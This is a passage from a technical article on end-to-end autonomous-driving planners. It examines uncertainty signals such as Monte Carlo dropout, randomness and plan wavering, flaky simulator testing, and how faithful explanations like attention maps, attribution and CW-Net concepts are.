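Later work also used the spread to decide which situations to test. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared small model cars with a simulated copy. They report that using the uncertainty measured in simulation could halve the number of physical tests needed. With 16 passes per image, the model car could process about 20 images a second.

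### Testing the signal on UniAD

Safe driving requires identifying when a planned trajectory is dangerous, which is different from identifying when the network is uncertain. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well Monte Carlo dropout identifies dangerous trajectories from UniAD, an end-to-end planner that detects road users, predicts their movements and outputs one trajectory.

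They ran UniAD once without dropout to get the plan, and labelled the plan a collision if another road user's true path came within one metre of the car during the next three seconds. By this definition, 8.1 percent of the plans collided. Then they ran the planning head, the last part of the network, four more times with 10 percent dropout in one of its components. The warning value was the spread of the four endpoints, calculated as the sum of their variances in the two directions.

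The team compared this with RiskMonitor, a separate network trained to predict the collision label without changing UniAD. The basic version receives UniAD's internal vectors for its plan and for the surrounding road users. The extended version also receives the distances between the planned trajectory and the trajectories predicted for other road users. The team tested all methods on 150 recorded scenes that were not used to train UniAD or the monitor.

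The table also includes a written rule that checks UniAD's plan for collisions against UniAD's own predictions, and an ensemble of five copies of UniAD. The team retrained the prediction and planning parts of each copy from a different seed. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. A random ranking would score about 8 percent.

| Warning signal | AUROC | Average precision |
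|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, four passes | 0.64 | 11.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.67 | 12.1% |
| Spread of the five copies' endpoints | 0.60 | 10.7% |
| Written rule | 0.79 | 36.6% |
| Written rule, vote of the five copies | 0.82 | 42.7% |
| RiskMonitor, basic | 0.82 | 36.0% |
| RiskMonitor, extended | 0.90 | 61.8% |

On the recorded drives, with thresholds set to catch half the collisions, 13 percent of the alarms from four-pass Monte Carlo dropout were correct, compared with 63 percent for the extended monitor. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations, the dropout signal had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while the extended monitor had 0.87. NeuroNCAP has only 14 scenes, so the recorded drives are stronger evidence.

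The monitor has an advantage over the dropout signal because it learned from collision labels. But the written rule didn't learn from them either, and it still did much better than dropout. The spread of the five retrained copies' endpoints predicted collisions about as poorly as dropout did, but the same copies were far more useful when each one checked its plan against the predicted paths of other road users. This suggests that the main problem is using the spread of a plan to measure its danger, and that a better way of producing the spread wouldn't help much.

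UniAD outputs a single trajectory, so the experiment doesn't directly test a network that scores many. The experiment also used dropout in only one small part of the planner. More passes made little difference, but dropout in the perception layers might have produced a different result.

Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP. Emergency stops triggered by the extended version reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. The monitor is still far from ready for a real car, because on the recorded drives, at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes, it missed about half of the situations in which UniAD planned a collision.

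### What the extra passes cost

Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training, but it needs extra computation. In the UniAD experiment, running the normal pass and ten dropout passes for each of 6,019 moments took 19 minutes on four data-centre processors, or about 0.76 processor-seconds per moment. Xiong and colleagues do not report the monitor's running time, but it adds only a few small networks to UniAD's normal pass.

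The time needed to run a trajectory scorer repeatedly with dropout on depends mainly on where the dropout is. Ten passes through everything after DrivoR's image network would add about 30 milliseconds, while ten complete passes would take 1.1 seconds, far too long for a planner that has to run ten times a second.

### Why a network can be consistently wrong

The spread measures how much the output depends on which units are missing, not how far the output is from the truth. In the example with 100 contributions of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.033 whether the trajectory is excellent or leads into a wall. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineers choose. A rate of 50 percent would raise the standard deviation to 0.1. The spread therefore has no fixed meaning until someone compares it with the network's actual errors.

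All the passes use weights learned from the same data, so they can share a mistake. If the simulator's labels never penalised speeding, for example, every version of the scorer may give a speeding trajectory a high score. Passes can also lack the same information. If dropout is applied only in the planning head, a cyclist that the perception layers fail to detect is absent from every pass.

Conversely, a large spread can be harmless. On an empty road, the passes may differ by several metres in how far the car should travel in three seconds, although all the plans are safe. The same difference behind a stopped van would give the same endpoint spread, even though some of those plans could hit the van.

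A trained monitor can also inherit the planner's detection failures. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold so that 10 percent of safe plans triggered the alarm. The extended monitor then caught 78.8 percent of collisions with road users that UniAD had detected, but only 17.5 percent of collisions with those UniAD had missed.

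## Sampled candidates and changing plans

With dropout off, a scorer gives the same output for the same input. The planner may still choose different trajectories in the same scene, because many generators draw their candidates at random.

### From noise to a trajectory

A diffusion generator learns to remove noise from trajectories. During training, the software writes an expert's trajectory as a list of numbers, x₀, and mixes it with random noise ε:

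xₛ = αₛx₀ + σₛε, where αₛ² + σₛ² = 1

The step number s sets the mixture. At low steps, α is close to 1 and the trajectory is almost intact, while at the highest step, α is close to 0 and the mixture is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and an encoding of the scene, and learns to recover the trajectory.

In operation, the generator has no expert trajectory, so it starts from pure noise. It estimates the clean trajectory, mixes that estimate with slightly less noise, and repeats. Pei and colleagues' generator takes 25 such steps.

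The starting noise can decide the manoeuvre, as a one-number example shows. Suppose drivers pass a box on the road on the left (+1) half the time and on the right (−1) the other half. Given a noisy number x, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is tanh(αx/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Let α rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.96, and let each step reuse the noise implied by the previous estimate. Starting from x = 0.2, the three estimates are 0.19, 0.44 and 1.00, so the car passes on the left. Starting from x = −0.2 reverses the sign of each estimate, so the car passes on the right.

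That calculation is deterministic after its random start. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind to plan paths for a four-legged robot. The candidate paths still differ from one another and from one run to the next because each starts from its own random noise.

A small candidate set may therefore lack a manoeuvre that the generator can produce. If a tenth of the trajectories it generates for a scene pass the stopped van, eight independent draws include no passing trajectory 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸), and 20 draws include none 12 percent of the time. In the earlier van example, passing scored 0.78 once the road was clear and creeping forward scored 0.60. For the same scene and scorer, the car therefore pulls out if the set includes a passing candidate and creeps forward if it doesn't.

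Generators can reduce this risk by making their draws less independent. Pei and colleagues pair each noise sample with one of eight learned vectors that steer candidates towards different manoeuvres. Another part of their network sets the number of candidates for each scene at two, four or eight.

### What a fixed seed removes

Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. If a program uses the same seed and draws its numbers in the same order, it gets the same sequence every time. Whether using the same seed makes a planner repeatable depends on where the planner's variation comes from.

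| Source of variation | What it changes | Does a fixed seed in operation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a generator or search | The candidates | Yes, if the program draws its numbers in the same order |
| A policy that draws its action at random | The choice among the candidates | Yes, on the same condition |
| The training seed | The network's weights | No, because training has already fixed them |
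| Timing and hardware | The order of calculations, or which sensor data a planning cycle uses | No |

A planner could treat its scores as probabilities and draw a trajectory at random instead of taking the one with the highest score. In the earlier DriveIRL example, the passing trajectory had a probability of about 3.5 percent. If the planner drew ten times a second, it would have about a 30 percent chance of choosing that trajectory at least once in a second. This would be a poor way to drive, even if the probabilities matched human choices perfectly.

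The abstract of *VADv2* (2024) is only weak evidence that its end-to-end planner chooses actions by random draws. It describes a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions and "samples one action to control the vehicle", but "samples" may just mean "selects". *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lists VADv2 among the planners that take the highest-scoring trajectory.

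The training seed affects how a planner ranks trajectories, although each trained copy can produce the same ranking every time it gets the same input. Pei and colleagues trained their planner from five seeds and reported the averages, which is useful for comparing methods. But a car would run only one of the five networks, and that network may drive better or worse than the average.

Hardware can change a result because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding is repeatable as long as the order stays the same. Graphics processors and programs that run several tasks at once don't always keep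 that order. The resulting differences are usually far too small to affect a choice, but timing can have larger effects. For example, a delay of a few milliseconds may make the planner use the previous camera image instead of the latest one.

A planner with a fixed random seed still depends just as much on the noise. TOAD, which searches for higher-scoring trajectories, is deterministic because Xu and colleagues always start it with seed 2. With seed 3 it would be equally deterministic and might choose another trajectory. A fixed seed lets engineers reproduce a decision they want to investigate, but it doesn't show that the decision is stable across seeds.

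### Near ties

A deterministic planner can still be hard to predict, because the car never receives exactly the same input twice. Camera noise, a difference of a few centimetres in a lidar point, or a slightly different starting position can change the scores. If two candidates are nearly tied, a small change can reverse their order.

Suppose the scores of two candidates differ by 0.01 on average, and input noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.0141. The order reverses when the error in the difference exceeds the gap:

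P(reversal) = Φ(−0.01/0.0141) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The candidate that usually scores lower wins in about 24 percent of cycles. Over ten independent cycles, or one second of driving, its probability of winning at least once is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94 percent. With a gap of 0.05 and the same noise, it would win about once in 5,000 cycles.

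Errors in successive cycles aren't fully independent. Camera noise changes with every image, but a partly hidden pedestrian may remain partly hidden for a second or more. If an error lasted the whole second, the probability of at least one reversal would stay at 24 percent, and if the ranking were reversed, the car would follow the lower-ranked plan throughout. Persistent errors therefore tend to make a planner settle on the wrong plan rather than switch back and forth, as it tends to do when errors change rapidly.

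Many near ties are harmless. Two trajectories that differ by five centimetres may swap ranks at every cycle with no visible effect. Near ties cause problems when the trajectories belong to different manoeuvres.

### Wavering between two plans

If the two candidates in the calculation pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the planner has nine chances to switch sides in ten independent cycles. It switches each time with probability 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.36, so it switches an average of 3.3 times in one second. The car starts to turn left, then right, and may continue almost straight towards the obstacle, even though each plan may be safe by itself.

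Wavering also leaves less time for either manoeuvre. Suppose the car is two seconds from the obstacle and has to move two metres sideways. A constant sideways acceleration a moves it ½at² metres in t seconds, so it needs 1 m/s², ignoring the need to straighten out again. If it wavers for one second without moving sideways, it then needs 4 m/s², which is a hard swerve.

Wang and colleagues observed this kind of failure in simulation, with their mobile robot rather than a car. The robot's planner generated new candidates at every cycle and chose one with a written cost function. Near symmetrical obstacles such as pillars, the planner alternated between the left and right sides, and the robot sometimes hit the pillar. When the team gave the generator the heading of the previous plan as an extra input, its candidates clustered around one side. The average success rate in two cluttered scenes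 rose from 86 to 93 percent.

In tests with the physical robot, the team also started each cycle from the previous plan instead of pure noise. The generator added some noise to that plan and ran only the later part of its ten denoising steps. This saves time and makes the new candidates likely to resemble the old plan.

### Feeding back the previous plan in a car

Song and colleagues studied the same problem in driving. They argue that taking the highest score at each moment can make a vehicle "tremble", because the highest-scoring trajectory may change from one cycle to the next. Their planner, MomAD, uses the previous plan in four steps:

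1. It generates 18 candidates, six for each of the commands left, right and straight on.
2. It converts the old and new trajectories to the same coordinates and finds the candidate closest to the previous plan.
3. It combines the internal vector for that candidate with the vectors for all candidates from the previous cycle, using cross-attention.
4. It generates a new set of candidates from the result and takes the one with the highest score.

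In the second step, MomAD measures how close two trajectories are using the Hausdorff distance. For each point on one trajectory, the planner finds the distance to the nearest point on the other. It does this in both directions and keeps the largest distance. If two plans stay within 20 centimetres of each other except for a final point that is three metres from the other plan, their Hausdorff distance is three metres, while the average distance would be much smaller.

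The team also introduced a measure of how much consecutive plans differ over the period they both cover. For six-second plans on turns from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, MomAD reduced this difference by 0.97 metres, or about a third, and the collision rate by 26 percent compared with SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator, MomAD's success rate was up to 16.3 percent higher.

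The turning test contains only 680 moments from 17 scenes, so the collision figure is probably based on few collisions. MomAD also receives more information about the past and is trained in a way that makes it less sensitive to perception errors, so greater consistency may not account for all of the improvement. The consistency measure doesn't distinguish necessary changes of plan from unnecessary ones, so a planner that never changed its plan would score very well.

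A car has to abandon its plan when a pedestrian steps into the road. An emergency stop is far, in Hausdorff distance, from a plan that continued for another 40 metres, so MomAD will rarely pick a stopping trajectory as the closest match. Its final choice still depends on the scores of the new candidates, so it can stop if they include a suitable trajectory. Pei and colleagues handle the problem with a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much the previous plan counts and is meant to fall when that plan no longer suits the scene.

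The trade-off is easiest to see in a simpler scheme, where the planner adds a bonus of 0.03 to the candidate it chose last time. In the near tie above, a planner following the better candidate switches away in 0.2 percent of cycles with this bonus. But if it starts with the worse candidate, it switches to the better one in 8 percent of cycles, down from 76 percent without the bonus. At ten cycles a second, it would follow the worse plan for 1.3 seconds on average before switching. A larger bonus would reduce wavering further but make the planner even slower to correct a mistake.

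Several newer planners also reuse past predictions to make driving more consistent, as noted in *MomWorld* (2026), which combines information about past motion with a prediction of how the scene will develop. These methods make a near tie less likely to change the manoeuvre while the car is carrying it out, but they do not remove near ties.

### Stable averages and changing scenes

Random draws may have little effect on a benchmark average. Xu and colleagues repeated TOAD's search with seeds 1 to 5 on four planners, without retraining any networks, so only the noise in the search changed. These are their EPDMS results on Navhard:

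| Planner | Without search | Average with search | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 49.2 | 0.41 |
| iPad | 34.7 | 50.4 | 0.41 |
| RAP-DINO | 39.6 | 49.4 | 0.20 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | 56.2 | 0.15 |

On NAVSIM's ordinary test, the standard deviations were 0.15 points or less. Even DrivoR's gain of 1.6 points on Navhard is about ten times its standard deviation, so a lucky seed doesn't explain the improvements. The team's main results all used seed 2, which wasn't consistently lucky. With that seed, iPad scored 49.8, below its five-seed average, and Hydra-MDP scored 49.7, above its own.

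Results in individual scenes can change even when the average is stable, because gains in some scenes cancel losses in others. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, and 100 of them are equally likely to pass (1) or fail (0) on each run. The standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 0.25), or 5 scenes, so the average has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Between any two runs, though, about 50 scenes change result.

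The seed results for TOAD fit a pattern like this, but they also fit small changes spread over many scenes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing each scene's results across seeds. The average may be enough for choosing between two planners, but an engineer investigating one dangerous junction needs to know how often the car fails there.

### How many clean runs are enough

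A planner that crashes in one of every ten runs of a scenario will still pass a single test 90 percent of the time, so when a planner's behaviour varies between runs, one pass is weak evidence that it handles the scenario safely.

More runs give a limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

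p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to 1 percent. With one failure in 300 runs, it could be as high as about 1.6 percent. These figures are for one scenario, so testing 1,000 scenarios to the same standard takes 300,000 runs. At ten seconds each, that is about 35 days of simulated driving.

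The runs also have to differ in ways that matter on the road. Running a deterministic simulator 300 times with the same seed tells testers no more than running it once. To learn how often the planner fails, they have to vary the seed or, if the planner makes no random draws, vary the input slightly. The limit then applies only to the variation they included. If the other car always arrives at the same moment, even 3,000 clean runs don't show what happens when it arrives half a second later.

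### When the simulator varies too

Some simulators give different results even when testers try to keep everything the same. Chance and colleagues studied CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times, with cars and pedestrians following fixed routes at a T-junction. The tests used no neural planner, so the differences between runs came from the simulator and the computer.

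The largest standard deviation in position was 59 centimetres, in a scenario where a car hit a pedestrian. The maximum was 31 centimetres when two cars collided, between three and seven centimetres when vehicles were present but nothing collided, and practically zero when only pedestrians were present. Most of the large differences appeared after a collision or when the computer was heavily loaded. When the team ignored everything after a collision and kept processor use at or below 75 percent, all positions stayed within the team's one-centimetre tolerance. The team used an old version of CARLA, so the exact distances may not apply to current versions.

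In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than about ten centimetres. At that rate, someone who made only 100 runs would see no deviation 74 percent of the time and might conclude that the simulator was deterministic. Chance and colleagues reported the largest variation they found because an average over all runs would have hidden the rare cases.

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1 and 74 percent of tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the combination and the requirement checked. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on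 the second. In another test, the car drove normally on one run, but on a different run it left the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building.

Pylot, a modular driving system, produced considerably fewer flaky tests than the end-to-end system Transfuser. The comparison covered only one system of each kind, so it doesn't show that end-to-end planners are less repeatable in general. Tests that checked only lane keeping were the least flaky. When Amini, Naseri and Nejati ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once.

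Estimates of how often tests are flaky depend heavily on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3 percent of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in another simulator, MetaDrive. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test on which MomAD improved, runs in CARLA, so small differences between planners on it are weak evidence without repeated runs.

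*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of its simulated tests were flaky, and the team removed them from its dataset. Removing them makes sense when training a program to predict test results, but it is risky when judging a car. A test's result can easily change between runs if the car only just avoids a crash, so removing flaky tests may remove the scenarios with the smallest safety margins.

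Repeating a test in one simulator can't reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They then searched for difficult roads using two simulators at once, favouring roads where the car failed in both. On average, 70 percent of the failures found this way also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 47 percent when the search used only one. A failure that appears in just one simulator may still be real if only that simulator models its cause correctly.

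Varying results also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. Engineers often shorten a failing test piece by piece, keeping each cut if the failure still occurs. When results vary, the failure may disappear by chance after a harmless cut, which makes the removed piece look essential. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) replaced the single run after each cut with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. They tested this on a lift system and a mobile robot, not on cars. The lift system's software made random choices, while the robot's behaviour varied mainly because of the simulator and the timing of its programs. For both, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because the cuts had removed events that added random variation.

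## What can be read from a scorer, and what cannot

Repeated tests can show how often a car brakes on a clear road, but they don't explain the braking. For a planner that scores trajectories, asking why the car braked can mean three things:

- What did the scorer predict? It may have given the braking trajectory a low risk of collision and every other trajectory a high one.
- Which inputs changed the prediction? A parked van may have raised the predicted risk, which would then fall if the van were gone.
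- What happened inside the network? Some units may respond to stopped vehicles, and later layers may turn that response into a lower score.

Any explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what caused the output. If a car stops next to a traffic cone, the cone is a plausible cause. To find out whether it is the real one, someone has to remove the cone and see whether the car still stops.

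### Sub-scores and the driving style

DrivoR's six sub-scores tell an engineer what the scorer predicted for each criterion. They also show which criterion decided between two candidates, because a written formula combines them:

score = NCᵃ × DACᵇ × DDCᶜ × (d TTC + e EP + f C) / (d + e + f)

Kirby and colleagues can change the weights a to f after training, and with them the driving style. They list two settings:

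| Sub-score | Standard weight | Cautious weight |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions (NC) | 1 | 10 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 1 | 13 |
| Driving direction (DDC) | 0 | 6 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 5 | 14 |
| Progress (EP) | 5 | 15 |
| Comfort (C) | 2 | 2 |

In the earlier collision example, candidate A has a predicted NC of 0.96 and full progress, and candidate B has a predicted NC of 0.995 and a progress of 0.85. All their other terms are 1. With the standard weights, A scores higher, 0.960 to 0.933. With the cautious weights, A drops to 0.96¹⁰, or 0.66, and B only to 0.88, so B scores higher. Progress has a slightly larger share of the average with the cautious weights (48 percent instead of 42), so the caution comes mainly from the exponents.

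"The planner chose B because collision risk now counts for more" is therefore a faithful explanation of the last step. Anyone can check it by changing the weights back, which isn't possible with the version of DrivoR that predicts only one overall number.

In Kirby and colleagues' tests, the cautious planner did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. The weights may not explain all of this. They can't affect which candidates the generator proposes, yet in the scene the team illustrates, the cautious planner's candidates are shorter and more spread out. The team also trained for 25 passes through the data for one benchmark and ten for the other, so part of the difference probably comes from training. They tuned the cautious weights on seven scenes that overlap with the test set, although the benchmark's organisers approved this.

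An NC sub-score of 0.96 doesn't show which road user the car might hit or when. It also doesn't show whether the network responded to a pedestrian at the kerb or to a shadow on the road.

### Cost maps and the detections beside them

The Neural Motion Planner's cost volume adds place and time to the prediction, and the choice of trajectory really does depend on those costs.

The planner also displays the vehicles it has detected. Zeng and colleagues argue that such outputs help engineers understand failures. But a separate branch calculates the costs, and in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), Sadat, Casas and colleagues object that such a planner might not use its detections when planning. Several people worked on both papers, so this is partly a criticism of their own earlier design. If the screen shows a box around an oncoming car and the ego vehicle waits, a viewer will connect the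 two, even if the detection did not affect the costs.

Sadat and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the costs from the display. Their network predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each 40-centimetre square of the surroundings, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. It has separate maps for different kinds of traffic, such as parked and oncoming vehicles, and for road users hidden from the sensors. The safety cost of a trajectory is then

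cost(τ) = Σₜ Σ꜀ [w꜀ o꜀(t) + w′꜀ o′꜀(t) v(t)]

Here o꜀(t) is the highest probability of type c among the squares that the car would cover at time t, and o′꜀(t) is the same with a safety margin around the car. The penalty for passing close to something increases with the speed v(t). Training sets the weights w꜀ and w′꜀.

If the map gives a probability of 0.6 that an oncoming vehicle will be where the passing trajectory ends, and the weight for oncoming vehicles is 50, this adds 30 to the cost, ignoring the speed term. Setting the probability to zero would remove exactly 30, so the map faithfully explains that part of the cost. The design also keeps uncertain objects that an ordinary detector would drop for falling below its threshold, so a cyclist with a probability of 0.3 still raises the cost.

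The map doesn't show why the network gave the cyclist a probability of 0.3. Its values may also drift from true probabilities, because the network that produces it is trained partly on planning errors. For example, training could raise the value at an empty spot if that made the plan more like the human driver's.

Most recent scorers have no such layer. FIRE-Drive's risk map, for example, influences the attention between candidates and the scene, but information can also reach the sub-scores without going through the map.

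### Attention on the rear camera

Attention weights seem to show which inputs mattered. In DrivoR, every scene token belongs to one of four cameras, so Kirby and colleagues can mark the camera the scorer attends to most for a given candidate.

In one of Kirby and colleagues' scenes, the car crosses a junction with a visible traffic light, but the scorer's attention falls mainly on the rear camera. They call this surprising and suggest that a sub-score for traffic lights, which DrivoR lacks, might draw more attention to the light. They also point out that DrivoR's compliance with traffic lights is still high, at 100 percent in Navhard's recorded scenes and 98.6 percent in its computer-generated ones.

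That compliance is weak evidence that the planner responds to the lights. In the same paper, a baseline that keeps the car at constant velocity reaches 99.3 and 98.0 percent, so ignoring a red light would lower a planner's score in few of the test scenes.

The attention map is also weak evidence that the scorer ignored the light. Cross-attention multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, so a token's effect depends on both. Suppose the rear camera's token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while the front camera's has a weight of 0.2 and a value of −2. The rear camera contributes 0.08 and the front camera −0.40, so the front camera has five times the effect with a quarter of the attention.

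If the rear camera adds 0.08 to every candidate's score and the front camera subtracts 0.40 from only one candidate's score, only the front camera affects the ranking.

DrivoR's rear camera may also look more important than it is because nearly all of its 16 registers are copies of each other. Suppose each of the 16 has a match of 1 with the candidate, while one front register has a match of 3 and the other 15 have 0. Leaving out the side cameras, the totals before normalising are

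rear: 16 × e¹ ≈ 43.5

front: e³ + 15 × e⁰ ≈ 35.1

Adding up the weights by camera gives the rear camera 55 percent, even though the front camera has the one register that stands out. The rear camera's 16 copies of the same register contain no more information than one would.

The attention map also omits some of the information that can affect a score. The network adds the candidate's own query to the attention output, so the trajectory's speed can affect the score without any attention to the scene. Candidates exchange information through self-attention, so information about part of the scene can reach one candidate through another candidate's query.

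The rear camera may still have mattered at that junction, perhaps because a car was following closely. To find out, an engineer could replace the rear image with one from a quiet street, score the same candidates again and see whether the ranking changes. Kirby and colleagues' attention maps don't show the results of such a test.

### Changing the input and scoring again

Input attribution estimates how much each input contributes to a score. A common method computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes slightly. For a camera image, this gives a map of which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

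Gradients measure a real effect on the output, but only for tiny changes. A sub-score between 0 and 1 usually comes from a sigmoid, the function s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the number the last layer produces. Its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. An input that raised the score to 0.999 can therefore have a gradient near zero.

Removing a whole object measures a larger change. This is easy in a modular planner, where an engineer can delete the object from the list that perception supplies. But removing objects one at a time can miss causes that back each other up. Suppose the passing trajectory behind the stopped van is blocked by both an oncoming car and a cyclist, with these invented scores:

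| Objects in the opposite lane | Score for passing |
|---|---|
| Car and cyclist | 0.05 |
| Cyclist only | 0.07 |
| Car only | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.85 |

Removing both the car and the cyclist raises the score by 0.80, but removing only the car raises it by 0.02 and removing only the cyclist raises it by 0.01, so testing one object at a time makes each seem unimportant. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average an object's effect over every order of removal. Removing the car raises the score by 0.02 if it goes first and by 0.79 if the cyclist has already been removed, which averages 0.405. The cyclist's average is 0.395, and the two averages add up to the full 0.80. With 20 objects there are more than a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the averages from a sample.

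Explaining why a scorer ranks one candidate trajectory above another requires attributing the difference between their scores to the inputs. For example, if a wet road lowers both scores equally, it has a large attribution for each score but none for the difference.

Removing an object from the input is harder when the planner works directly from camera images. Deleting a car means painting in the road behind it, and the edited image may be unlike those the planner was trained on. A change in the score could then come from the editing instead of the missing car.

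A correct attribution can show that a parked van lowered a score, but it doesn't reveal what happened inside the network. For example, it can't show whether the network treated the van as a stopped vehicle, a wall or a car about to pull out.

### CW-Net: a scorer with named units

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional tried to make that internal step readable in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) modifies the last part of an existing scorer so that the score has to pass through a concept layer, whose units are trained to represent named situations.

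The original planner scores each candidate in two steps:

zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ), then rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

Here h is the encoded scene, τᵢ is a candidate, zᵢ is an unnamed vector that combines the two, and the reward rᵢ is higher for more human-like trajectories. The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net replaces the reward layer R with two new parts:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The classifier C gives each candidate a value for every concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The new reward layer R′ calculates the reward from those values alone. The team trained C on labels for types of scene, and trained R′ to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. They froze the rest of the planner, which consists of the scene encoder, the generator and E. A screen in the car shows the chosen trajectory's concepts as percentages.

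In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, every driving metric stayed within 1 percent of the original planner's result. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in a nuPlan contest, though weaker at starting from a stop.

The reported concepts were much less accurate. On scenes held back from training, mean accuracy was 54 percent, precision (the share of reported concepts that are correct) was 23 percent, and recall (the share of concepts in the labels that the classifier finds) was 77 percent. A single concept with all three values would apply to about 164 of every 1,000 scenes. The classifier would find it in 126 of those scenes, miss it in 38, and wrongly report it in another 423. A classifier that never reported the concept would be 84 percent accurate.

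Some of these errors may come from the labels. If a scene has both a cyclist and a stopped vehicle but its label names only one, correctly reporting the other counts as a mistake. Even so, a precision of 23 percent makes the screen a poor guide to what is on the road.

A scorer's report that is wrong about the road could still be a good guide to the planner's behavior. If the scorer reports a stopped vehicle where there is none, and the car brakes because of that, the report correctly explains the braking.

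### Three stops on the road

The team then put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher. In each of three situations, the screen contradicted what the driver believed:

| Situation | Driver's first belief | What the screen showed | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car kept stopping near parked cars | A passenger pick-up zone ahead was the cause | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car set off once the driver had moved it away from the parked cars |
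| The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone | The cone was the cause | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | The car stopped at the same place without the cone |
| The car kept stopping for a cyclist | The planner was responding to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent | Rule-based backup systems had stopped the car |

The parked-car test supports the explanation on the screen, but moving the car also changed its position relative to the pick-up zone and everything else around it. The team used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concept classifier ran beside the original reward layer, so the concepts had no effect on the score. Any link between "Close to another vehicle" and the stopping was only a correlation.

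The cone test is better evidence because only the presence of the cone changed. After aligning the runs with and without it in time, the team found that the distance between their curves was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across the tests, the car also tended to slow down when "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50 percent.

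This shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. It doesn't show directly that the concept caused it, since something else at that spot could have triggered both the concept and the braking. A direct test would hold that unit at its usual value for a clear road, leave the others alone and see whether the planner still selected a stop.

The test also didn't show what the network had mistaken for a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why. They suggest combining it with their earlier method, which compared each situation with specific examples from the training data. In his post about the work, Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers resolve the problem, but he doesn't describe the fix.

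In the cyclist example, the useful information was the absence of a concept. The driver noticed the low reading and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because although perception had detected the cyclist, the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit this one.

The reading indicated the problem but not its cause. Since the classifier misses nearly a quarter of the concepts that are present, a low value might have meant only that the classifier had failed. Kenny and colleagues suggest different causes, which would need different repairs. In their analysis of the test they attribute the problem to the missing input, while in their conclusion they suggest that the training data had too few cyclists or that the training loss worked badly.

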